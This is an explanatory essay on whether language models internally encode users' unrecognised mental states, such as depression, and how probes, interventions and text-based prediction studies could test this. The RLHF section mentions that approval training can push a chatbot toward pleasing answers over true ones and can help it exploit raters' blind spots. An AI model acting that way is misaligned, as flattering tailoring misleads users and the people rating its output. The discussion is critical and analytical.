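# Can AI models encode mental states that users do not know they have, and how could anyone tell?

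## What the question asks

Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of a text. A network that does this well may come to form internal estimates of its users, including their mood, their health and what they want, without anyone programming them in. Researchers call such an estimate a user model. Whether it can include something the user has not realised is partly a question about machines and partly an old one about how well people know themselves.

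Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wakes at four in the morning and cannot concentrate at work. She asks for a better evening routine and a way to get through her backlog. She does not think of herself as depressed and does not mention her mood. Three months later, a doctor diagnoses depression. Did the model already encode her depression while it was giving her advice about caffeine and screens?

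For the answer to be yes, three things must be true, and each needs its own evidence because a study can establish one without the others. First, she must have been depressed at the time of the conversation. The later diagnosis doesn't establish this, since the illness may have begun after the conversation, and a clinical interview in the same week would be much better evidence. Second, she must have been unaware that she was depressed. Her silence about it in the chat is weak evidence, because people often leave out things they know, so somebody would have had to ask her at the time. Third, the network's internal numbers must have carried the information that she was depressed. The network's advice isn't enough to establish this, because a network may hold an estimate that doesn't affect its answer, and it may also offer a kind remark about self-care to anybody who sleeps badly.

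### From words to activations

A language model first cuts a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, commonly several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that in "since March I have been so tired" the numbers at "tired" can come to reflect "March". A second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list that is already there. After layer ℓ, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, set out, the running total is

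h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the list that the token started with. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing an input. At the end of the stack the network converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations hold more information than those probabilities show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists what earlier researchers had recovered from activations: the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, whether a statement is true, and the right answer in cases where the model then gave a wrong one.

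A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. When researchers say that a property is a direction in that space, they mean that activations shift along one fixed line as the property grows stronger. For example, if activations had only two entries and low mood lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8), one would measure its strength by multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. An activation of (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and an activation of (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2, so low mood would register much more strongly in the first conversation than in the second. Mood is a particular blend of the two entries, not either one alone. A property can lie along any blend, because no operation on the running total singles out its individual entries.

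Models develop these directions during training, without anyone choosing them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe one that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active in response to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, indirect descriptions of it, and pictures of it. It formed because telling the bridge apart from other things helps to predict text.

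It is still unclear how far this picture generalises. The claim that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear methods work for many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that no single straight line captures. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a given model, place inside it, definition of the property and set of data, so "the depression direction" is shorthand. This matters for mental states because a direction that separates people who write about their depression from people who do not may be useless for the woman with the sleep problem, who has not written about depression.

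### Decodable, used and true

Activations encode a property when they carry information about it that somebody can recover. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines carrying information through a standard quantity, the mutual information between an internal state R and a property z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

H(z) is the uncertainty about the property before one knows the model's internal state, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of a group of users are depressed, the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit. A reading of the activations that is right for 80% of the depressed users and 80% of the others leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.28 bits of information. Any amount above zero counts as encoding, so this standard is easy to meet.

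Carrying information is a low standard because almost everything carries information about almost everything else. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the information about the streets and ignores the ink. A network's activations could carry information about a user's depression in much the same way that the map carries information about the ink. Early waking, flat sentences and a stray "what's the point" all leave traces in the activations. With the right labels, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off activations, to detect depression from those traces. The probe's success would not show that any later step in the network also detects it.

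Finding out whether the model uses the information takes an intervention. Barez and colleagues describe two. In one, researchers delete the part of an activation h that lies along the direction w which a probe has found, replacing h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In the other, they copy that part from one input into another. They might take it from a conversation with a depressed user, insert it into a conversation with a user who is well, and see whether the advice shifts. Both have weaknesses. If deletion changes nothing, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. If deletion does change the output, the cut may have damaged something adjacent.

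Even a successful intervention doesn't show whether the estimate is true of the person. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the Anthropic researchers forced the bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction caused the answer, even though the answer was false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats accuracy and use as separate requirements, and compares them with an earlier proposal by the philosopher Harding that a genuine representation must be capable of misrepresenting its object. A chatbot could adjust all its advice to depression when the user instead has, for example, a thyroid disorder.

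The reading could also be wrong for a more ordinary reason, which is that the direction may track something related to the mental state instead. The direction that responded to the bridge was not necessarily specific to it. A direction for bridges or famous landmarks would have responded too, so the researchers had to check what else activated it. Mental states have many closely related alternatives. A direction that appears to track depression may track tiredness, bad sleep, or a habit of writing at four in the morning.

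### Undisclosed and unrecognised states

An undisclosed state is one that the user knows about but has not mentioned, while an unrecognised state is one that the user has but does not know about, or would not report if asked. Suppose researchers ask a thousand people whether they are depressed, withhold the answers from a model, and then find that its activations predict them. This shows that the model encodes an undisclosed state, not an unrecognised one, because everyone who answered yes already knew they were depressed.

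Interviews with people who have had depression suggest how someone can be unaware of their own mental state. In *Patients understanding of depression associated with chronic physical illness*, people with past depression had not recognised that anything abnormal was developing, and those around them noticed it sooner. One man with heart disease and diabetes recalled, "Well I never noticed it. Everybody else noticed that my mood had changed." In *Patient perspectives on group problem management plus*, a 64-year-old woman in rural Malawi had lived with her symptoms for so long that she took them for her way of life.

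Others notice that something is wrong but give it a different name. *Contemplating Help-Seeking in Perinatal Psychological Distress* reviews studies in which some of the new mothers attributed their confusion to tiredness and lost sleep. A mother in *Insecure Attachment and Other Help-Seeking Barriers among Women Depressed Postpartum* had concluded from her sadness that she did not want to be a mother, while everyone around her told her that this was what parenthood was like. *Using consumer perspectives to inform the cultural adaptation of psychological treatments* cites a study of 80 Indian outpatients in which 18.8% called their problem a bodily illness and 10% a nerve problem. It is debatable how much these people failed to know, since they knew that they felt dreadful but lacked a doctor's category for it. A model that moved from "tension" to "depression" in such a case would be reclassifying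 what the person had said, which is easier than detecting a feeling the person had not noticed.

Denial is harder to place. From outside, not knowing looks much like not saying, so cases of denial fall somewhere between the unrecognised and the undisclosed. The heart patients in *Screening and referral is not enough* had clinically significant symptoms on a standard questionnaire, yet all but three of those interviewed resisted the language of mental illness, including some who had reported suicide attempts. One said "I'm not depressed" before describing a very dark place in her mind. A person who talks like this may sincerely disbelieve the label, or may half accept it and dislike the word. In *Exploring the Experiences of Receiving a Diagnosis of Depression*, a study of Black African Christians in the UK, one participant traced his denial to a belief that Black people are strong.

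The remaining possibility is that the state has not yet developed. If the woman with the sleep problem became depressed only in the second month, she had no depression to overlook on the day of the conversation. A network whose activations predicted her diagnosis would have encoded a risk of depression, and that prediction could be right without her having been ignorant of her own mind. This difficulty arises constantly in studies of what people write before a diagnosis.

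These interviews are good evidence that unrecognised depression exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. The samples are small, and most of the participants are recalling a time before they were diagnosed. They now accept the diagnosis, which affects how they remember that time. In *Explicit and implicit information needs of people with depression*, users of an online support forum commonly reported that they had at first failed to recognise their condition, but some described a long period before they were willing to accept it, which may mean that they had suspected it all along.

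### How well people know their own minds

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and behaviour. When asked why they did something, people pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. In the best-known demonstration, shoppers in a shopping centre chose between pairs of stockings. They were unaware that the position of a pair affected their choice, and denied it when the experimenters suggested it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Introspection*, 2010). In a later experiment by other psychologists, participants pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed the switch only 28% of the time. One man who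 had picked a dark-haired woman explained that he had chosen the face in front of him because he loved blondes.

Some of the evidence that Nisbett and Wilson collected comes closer to the woman's situation. In one experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions changed. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new view as the one they had always held. If people can miss a change of opinion within a week, they might also miss a slow decline in mood over several months, although the experiment did not test that. In another study, insomniacs blamed their poor sleep on stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked ordinary causes such as overheated rooms, late exercise and irregular hours. Their mistake was the opposite of the woman's, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating bad sleep in a message as a sign of a troubled mind.

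But Nisbett and Wilson limit their argument to the causes of mental states and the processes that produce them. They grant that a person knows what he is attending to and what he currently senses, and that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say he knows his own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. Someone who cannot explain why she is sad may still know that she is sad, so their paper alone does not show that unrecognised depression is likely.

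The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), arguing that people make gross errors about their experience while they are having it, even when they reflect calmly. In his example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He considers this honestly and finds no anger, but he is wrong: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect." A chatbot would have to do something close to what his wife does, using text instead of a face. But the example is an anecdote, and it assumes that his wife is right. Schwitzgebel also concedes that some experiences, such as seeing bright red in good light, are too obvious to mistake easily. Much of his argument about emotion concerns finer details, such as whether joy is felt in the head or the chest. People could be very bad at judging those details and still know that they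 have been miserable for months.

There is also experimental evidence on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which people judged whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order and then reported how they had done it. Those who said they had run through the letters in between took longer when they reported a longer run, while those who said they had just known the answer were fast however far apart the letters were. Their reports matched their reaction times, which were measured independently.

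Most feelings have no such check. The encyclopedia notes that researchers have no generally accepted measure of attitudes or pain that overrides people's own reports. If a model's activations indicated anger and the user sincerely denied it, no accepted measure could settle the disagreement. Depression is an easier case, because a doctor diagnoses it from a pattern that lasts for weeks and includes sleep, appetite, energy and interest as well as mood. A person can report every part of that pattern correctly without recognizing the pattern. Something close to this happened with the heart patients, whose own answers produced the questionnaire score that conflicted with their view of themselves. A system working from text also has the best chance of detecting this kind of unrecognized state, since the parts of the pattern can appear one at a time in messages about sleep and work.

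## Why training to predict can produce inferences nobody programmed

A network might learn to look for that pattern without anyone programming it to. The argument for this starts with how people produce text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes how a person's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and then to produce words that carry out that intention. A language model receives only the words. Andreas adds in a footnote that real text also depends on other parts of the writer's state of mind, such as emotion.

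These hidden facts affect a person's words, so knowing them helps to predict the next ones. Suppose a message begins "I keep thinking that I should". An exhausted person and a person about to go on holiday would probably finish it differently, so a predictor that could tell which of them was writing would guess better on average. At each token, the training procedure computes an error, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 1/4, the error is 2 bits, and if p was 1/2, it is 1 bit. The procedure then adjusts the network slightly to make the error smaller. Any internal change that lowers the error serves this purpose, including a better estimate of the writer's state, even though the formula has no term for exhaustion or depression.

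*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the argument that the most efficient way to compress a huge collection of texts may involve encoding the hidden variables that generated them, including what the writers believed and meant to communicate.

A model can learn to infer a hidden fact about a writer even if the writer doesn't know it. A low mood can change a person's words whether or not they have noticed the mood, and the training error depends only on the words. Researchers have looked for such unnoticed changes in people's pronouns before a breakup.

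Probability theory gives the argument an exact form. If s stands for a possible hidden state of the writer, the best prediction is a weighted average over all such states:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | s, text) × p(s | text).

The first factor is the probability that someone in state s would write that word next, and the second is the probability of that state given the text so far. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same equation, with concepts in place of mental states, to explain how GPT-3 could complete "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On their account, the network infers the concept that the examples share and uses it to predict the next word. They proved that such predictions become optimal as the examples accumulate, assuming that the network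 fits its training data exactly and that the right concept is distinct enough from the alternatives.

The equation is true of any perfect predictor, however it works. A network could output the right average without computing either factor, just as someone who has memorised the times tables can answer 7 × 8 without multiplying. Only experiments can establish whether a network contains a separate estimate of s.

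### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of writers are in a certain state, and that "I" makes up 6% of their words and 4% of everyone else's. (These figures are invented.) A text of 200 words contains 12 uses of "I", which is exactly 6%. If each word is an independent draw, this evidence favours the state by a factor of

(0.06/0.04)^12 × (0.94/0.96)^188 ≈ 2.48.

Each "I" is 1.5 times as likely when the writer is in the state as when they aren't, and each of the other 188 words is slightly less likely. Together, these differences multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.48, giving odds of about 0.28 to 1, or a probability of about 22% that the writer is in the state.

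Someone outside the state would use "I" 8 times in 200 words on average, so four extra uses have more than doubled the estimate. Few human readers would notice the difference, but a network can detect it and combine it with hundreds of other equally faint cues.

If the writer continues at the same rate for 2,000 words, the factor becomes 2.48 to the tenth power, or nearly 9,000, and the estimate rises above 99%. But nobody could be that sure of a person's mental state from their use of a pronoun.

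One mistake in the calculation is ignoring how much people differ. Some people who are well have always used "I" for 6% of their words. Suppose individual rates follow a bell curve centered on 4% for people outside the state and 6% for people in it, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both groups. A very long text would reveal the writer's own rate, but a rate of 6% is only about 7.4 times as common among people in the state as among people outside it. The estimate would level off at about 45%, however much she wrote.

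The calculation also treats words as independent, which they are not. An account of a job interview is full of "I" because of its topic. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) describes a general form of this called burstiness, in which a rare word that has occurred once in a document tends to recur there more often than its average frequency predicts. Common words also vary from text to text. The hundredth "I" therefore adds much less evidence than the first. *The Latent Bernoulli-Gauss Model for Data Analysis* (2010) notes that assuming independence is well known to cause overconfidence.

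Real pronouns are probably weaker evidence than the invented ones. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a study of Turkish teenagers, cites earlier research that found a small association between using "I" and depression. In one analysis it cites, the association shrank substantially after controlling for negative emotion in general. The Turkish study found no association, perhaps because Turkish speakers often drop the pronoun. The association can also reverse depending on the topic. In *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder*, depressed participants used "I" more when they described negative memories, and healthy participants used it more when they described positive ones.

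More text of the same kind therefore soon stops improving the estimate. A confident estimate needs different kinds of evidence, or a record of how this person usually writes. A chatbot with access to a year of the woman's messages could compare her 6% this month with her usual 4%, so the differences between people would matter much less.

### Estimates that formed without labels

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI gave an early demonstration that prediction can produce such estimates. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned only to predict the next byte, without ever receiving the star ratings. It used an older design than the transformer and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, or units.

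When the researchers fitted simple classifiers to this summary, they found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On film reviews from IMDB, a classifier using only that unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for one using all 4,096 units, so the single unit held almost everything the network had retained about sentiment. The network also used the unit when generating text. It wrote favourable reviews when the researchers held the unit at a high value and hostile ones, sometimes with a kind sentence included, when they held it at a low value.

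This is only weak evidence that models can encode mental states people don't know they have. Reviewers know whether they liked a product, and they usually say so. Other researchers had earlier used labels to train a classifier on short sequences of words, and it reached 91.87% accuracy on the same film reviews, so most of the sentiment was in the wording. But Radford's network formed its estimate of sentiment without the labels that the earlier classifier needed.

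Andreas ran a small experiment with 10,000 artificial documents by three types of imaginary author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed both. Each document listed ten propositions that its author believed but didn't state the author's type. After a network had learned to predict these documents, a linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new documents, compared with a third expected from guessing. Real authors are far less regular than these, and their moods don't correspond to fixed lists of sentences.

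In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether networks hold the second factor in the equation, the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. They trained small transformers on sequences from random processes whose hidden states they knew, so they could calculate the ideal estimate after every token. For a process with three hidden states, these estimates form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which estimate belonged to which input.

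Their other process had 36 possible ideal estimates, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token and differed only in what they implied about later ones. The network still represented these estimates differently. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between the ideal estimates (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This matters for mental states because a user's mood may affect the next paragraph without affecting the next word. The researchers could read these estimates accurately only from all the layers together, so a search in the final layer alone would have missed them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention, which processes all the positions in a text in parallel, can approximate this token-by-token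 updating.

In these processes, a handful of hidden states governed all of the network's input, whereas a user's depression is one of thousands of influences on what she types.

### Training on approval

Chatbots also go through a later stage of training that could lead them to model their users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the chatbot's answers, and developers adjust the network to give highly rated answers more often. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that RLHF naturally leads models to estimate what their users are like in order to tailor answers to them. A beginner and an expert programmer may rate the same explanation very differently, so a network that can tell them apart can earn high ratings from both. As with prediction, the score depends on hidden facts about a person that nobody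 has to specify.

But approval training favours whatever the person will like, which may not be what is true or useful. Choi and colleagues warn that an accurate user model also makes it easier to exploit gaps in a rater's judgment. They suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the tailoring. The two kinds of training could favour different answers for the woman with the sleep problem. If she would dislike hearing that she might be depressed, approval training favours an answer about caffeine and screens, even if the network's activations contain strong evidence of depression.

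Estimates that form during prediction training probably survive this later stage. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting a web forum discussion requires simulating its participants, including their goals and personality traits. They also cite evidence that a model's internal features mostly keep their meaning when developers turn it into an assistant. Researchers have measured user models in finished chatbots, but those chatbots have gone through both kinds of training, so the measurements don't show which kind produced the estimates.

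### Screening people out without a variable for it

In her 2016 TED talk *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci applied this reasoning to hiring. She described companies that train a system on the records of past employees and use it to find applicants who resemble their best performers. A friend of hers had built a system that, by Tufekci's account, could predict depression from social media posts months before any symptoms. At a conference for human resources managers, Tufekci asked one of them whether her hiring system might be weeding out people with a high risk of future depression without her knowledge. The company couldn't check by looking for a variable labeled "higher risk of depression", because a system that learns from data has no such variable. Checking the balance of men and women wouldn't reveal it either.

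Tufekci raised this as a possibility and didn't point to a particular hiring system that did it. To see how it could happen, suppose that half of the applicants at high risk of depression have a gap in their employment history, compared with a tenth of the other applicants. A system that rejects everyone with a gap will turn away half of the people at risk and a tenth of everyone else, even if it has no record of anyone's mental health.

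The gap is a proxy, a variable that carries information about another one, so deleting the sensitive variable achieves little. In the earlier equation, deletion removes the record of s but leaves p(s | everything else) unchanged. If the company deletes the gap too, the system can recover it from the start and end dates of previous jobs. Deleting every proxy would also make the system much less useful, since work history helps predict performance for reasons that have nothing to do with depression. Measures of performance can themselves be proxies. In Orrick's *AI + Hiring*, a speaker recalls a former senior official at the US employment regulator who was losing sleep over hiring algorithms that look for possibly discriminatory measures of productivity.

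However, a system can screen people out in this way without estimating depression. A system that rejects applicants with employment gaps may not distinguish someone who was ill from someone who was raising a child. Tufekci's argument is stronger as a warning about the effects of such systems than as an account of what they encode.

### What a message can and cannot contain

However well a network learns to interpret messages, it can't get more out of one than the message contains. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a network computes its activations R from a text alone, then for any state z of the writer,

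I(R, z) ≤ I(text, z),

where I is mutual information, the measure that Yetman uses to define carrying information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the theorem to BERT, an early transformer language model, and proved that its activations can't provide more information about a linguistic property than the sentence itself does. The same holds for users. If a woman with depression and a woman with a thyroid disorder send exactly the same message, the network computes exactly the same activations for both. Its training may tell it which condition is more common among people who write such things, but not which of them this woman has. A chatbot that also receives her earlier conversations, or a recording of her voice, has more to work with.

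*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, different inputs almost surely produce different activations. Billions of tests on six language models found no exceptions, and the paper presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations at one layer. In principle, then, the activations contain everything about the woman that her message does. But the proof also covers networks with random parameters, before any training. Measured by mutual information, an untrained network encodes her depression as well as a trained one does, so mutual information can't show that a model has inferred anything.

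Training changes how easily someone can extract the information. A message in cipher contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes this point about BERT, whose activations are much more useful to other programs than the raw sentences are. It proposes a measure of information that processing can increase. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure for observers with limited computing power, and concludes that computation can create information these observers can use.

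A network could encode a mental state that a user has not recognised, even though it has less information about her than she does, because it may combine evidence that she has not combined.

### Whether a faint signal is worth learning

A message may contain a signal that a network never learns to use. In the worked example, a predictor that knew the writer's state for certain would reduce its error by only about 0.0006 bits per word, on average, when predicting whether the next word is "I". Radford's network had an error of 1.12 bits per byte, or between 6 and 7 bits for a typical English word and the space after it, which is about 10,000 times as large. Depression affects more than one word, so estimating it would help more than this, but a network with limited capacity might still reduce its error more by learning something else.

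Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied networks that have more features to represent than dimensions. They trained small networks to compress as many as 10,240 features into a much shorter list of numbers and then recover them. Under some training settings, the networks represented the most common features cleanly and ignored the rest. Under others, they represented nearly all the features, but in overlapping directions that caused the features to interfere with each other. Four families of openly available language models behaved like the networks with overlapping features, and when features overlap this way, the interference shrinks as models get wider. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to find rare mental states in a large model. But the small networks received their features directly as input, whereas a language model has to infer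 a mood from many separate words before it can represent it.

A network may also predict well without estimating the hidden fact. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict them accurately, even in solar systems that were new to it. The simulation used Newton's laws, and the researchers tested whether the network had learned something like gravitational force by training it further on a small number of true force values. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have generalised well from these, but this one predicted forces poorly. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which data the researchers used. It seemed to have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits.

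The results of Shai and colleagues don't contradict this. They tested whether a linear map could recover a hidden state from a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the hidden state when it learns a new task. A network could pass one test and fail the other. A language model could likewise have one shortcut for complaints about sleep and another for flat, hopeless sentences. It might predict the words of depressed users very well without combining these clues into an estimate of depression. The hidden-variable argument is a reason to look for a combined estimate, but researchers have to examine a particular model to find out whether it has one.

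## Signs in people's language before they report a state

Looking for an estimate of depression inside a model makes sense only if people's words contain enough evidence to form one. Researchers can test whether they do without examining a model. They use what people wrote or said at one time to predict what happened to them later, then compare the predictions with an independent record of what happened (the ground truth). Two early studies of this kind, from 2018 and 2021, used methods far simpler than a modern language model.

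### Facebook posts before a diagnosis

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, recruited patients in a city emergency department who agreed to share their medical records and Facebook history. Of these, 114 had written at least 500 words on Facebook before a diagnosis of depression first appeared in their records. For each of them, the researchers chose five patients without such a diagnosis and used only their posts from before the date of that first diagnosis. They excluded one person who had written too little, which left 683 patients.

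The researchers measured how often each person used about 5,400 words and two-word phrases, and how much they wrote about each of 200 topics, which software had found by grouping words that occur together. They fitted a statistical model to nine tenths of the patients, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. The model's AUC was 0.69, which means that a random patient with a later diagnosis scored higher than a random patient without one 69% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Screening questionnaires did about as well when another team checked them against medical records, although the people in that comparison were elderly.

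Posts written closer to the diagnosis were more informative. Among 307 patients who had posted in every period the researchers examined, posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. Posts written between nine and three months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.62, which is weak but better than chance.

Patients with a later diagnosis wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often, and they wrote more about sadness, loneliness and hostility. But the topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis was hospitals, pain and surgery. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that depressed people visit emergency departments more than others do. Doctors also have more chances to record depression in someone who is often in hospital, so part of the signal may reflect who gets diagnosed rather than who is depressed.

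### Reddit posts before a breakup

In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation* (2021), Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn studied 6,803 people who had posted about a breakup in the Reddit forum r/BreakUps. The researchers analysed more than a million of these people's posts across Reddit, from up to a year before the breakup to a year after it. About three months before the breakup, the writers began to use "I" more and "the" and "a" less, and their style became more personal and informal. This happened even in posts about sports, cooking or travel. According to UT Austin News' *Use of Pronouns May Show Signs of an Impending Breakup* (2021), the change peaked on the day of the breakup, lasted about six months, and was similar whether people had left their partner or been left.

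The finding is an average across thousands of writers, which lets researchers detect a shift in the use of "I" that is far too small to stand out in any one person's posts. The dates are also approximate, because the researchers counted from when people posted about the breakup, and some couples had presumably separated earlier.

### What an AUC of 0.69 means for one person

A doctor or an app has to make a decision about each person separately, usually by flagging everyone whose score is above some cut-off. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, and that the cut-off correctly leaves 80% of the other 900 unflagged. (This percentage is the specificity.) The share of depressed people it catches, called the sensitivity, depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC determines the distance d between the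 centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d/√2), so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.69) ≈ 0.70.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the well group. The centre of the depressed group is 0.70 standard deviations above that of the well group, so the cut-off is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14 above the depressed group's centre, and about 44% of depressed people score above the cut-off.

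The system therefore flags 44 people who are depressed and 180 who are not. A flag raises the probability that someone is depressed from 10% to about 20%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 7%. The figure of 44 will change if the real scores aren't bell-shaped, but the figure of 180 depends only on the specificity and the number of people who are not depressed.

The same calculation gives these results for other systems and cut-offs:

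| AUC | Specificity | Depressed people flagged (of 100) | Well people flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 80% | 44 | 180 | 20% |
| 0.69 | 95% | 17 | 45 | 28% |
| 0.73 | 80% | 51 | 180 | 22% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 83 | 180 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 57 | 45 | 56% |

A stricter cut-off makes each flag more likely to be correct but misses more depressed people. At 80% specificity, the system would wrongly flag one in five people who are not depressed. Because far more people are well than depressed, most flags would be wrong even if the system caught every depressed person.

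### Newer studies

The closest recent counterpart to these studies is *Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence* (Antonacci and colleagues, 2026), which analysed recorded interviews about stressful events with 204 children aged 9 to 13. None of the children had a diagnosis at the time, according to NIH's *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026). When the researchers assessed them again four or six years later, about a fifth had a mood or anxiety disorder. How the children spoke predicted this better than what they spoke about. The warning signs included expressions of absolute certainty, the word "I", and function words such as prepositions.

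Language considerably improved predictions of later symptoms, which were measured on a continuous scale. With it, Antonacci and colleagues could explain 16.2% of the variation between children, compared with 7.0% from only demographic facts and experts' ratings of how much stress each child had been through. Language improved predictions of diagnoses only slightly. The AUC was 0.70 without language and 0.71 to 0.74 with it, depending on the method, and simple word counts did as well as a transformer. With so few children, the uncertainty around each of these figures is much larger than the differences between them. Stanford's *How children talk can indicate risk for future mental health problems* calls the predictions "very accurate", which seems too strong for an AUC of 0.73.

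It is also unclear whether the predictions relied on the children's words or the interviewer's. To interpret the transformer's predictions, the researchers listed the 100 sentences it associated most strongly with high risk and the 100 it associated most strongly with low risk. Many look like the interviewer's questions, such as "Okay, and what happened?" on the high-risk list and "Antidepressants, stimulants, lithium?" on the low-risk list. An interviewer asks what happened after a child mentions an event, so the predictions may partly reflect the number of bad events. The Stanford article presents references to therapists as one of the strongest signs of resilience, but the interview script includes a routine question about seeing a counsellor or psychiatrist, and routine questions make up more of the transcript when a child has few bad events to describe.

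*Large Language Models Can Forecast Suicidal Ideation From Future Self-Narratives* describes a method that relies more directly on what a language model learns from prediction. The researchers interviewed 164 adults, many at raised risk of suicide, about their future selves. One language model then wrote two stories about each person's future, one with a possible suicide event and one without. The researchers measured how well a second model could predict each story from the interview, using perplexity, which is calculated from the same error that networks minimise in training. If the model's error on a text averages 3 bits per token, the perplexity is 2³ = 8. Among people whose suicide story was the easier of the two to predict, 82.8% reported suicidal thoughts eighteen months later, compared with 47.6% of the rest. The AUC was 0.70.

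*Leveraging Large Language Models and Patient Portal Messages for Early Identification* reports that the model Llama 3.1 8B detected depression from heart patients' messages to their clinic an average of 660 days before doctors first recorded it. The model caught 84% of cases, and about half of its flags were right. The lead time comes from 2,314 patients who were all eventually diagnosed, so it doesn't show how the model would perform on patients who never become depressed. And a patient who writes to her clinic that she feels hopeless has already reported her state, so an early flag in her case shows that the clinic was slow to record her depression.

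Work on psychosis has mostly addressed a different question. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tested 11 models on interviews with 373 people, most of whom specialists had judged to be at high risk. The best model agreed with the specialists 80% of the time, but it also labeled 42% of the people not at high risk as high-risk, usually because it treated ordinary experiences as symptoms. The specialists' judgment is also a poor forecast. Most people who receive the related label "ultra-high risk" never develop psychosis, according to *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, so a model could match the specialists perfectly and still be wrong about the futures of most people it labels high-risk.

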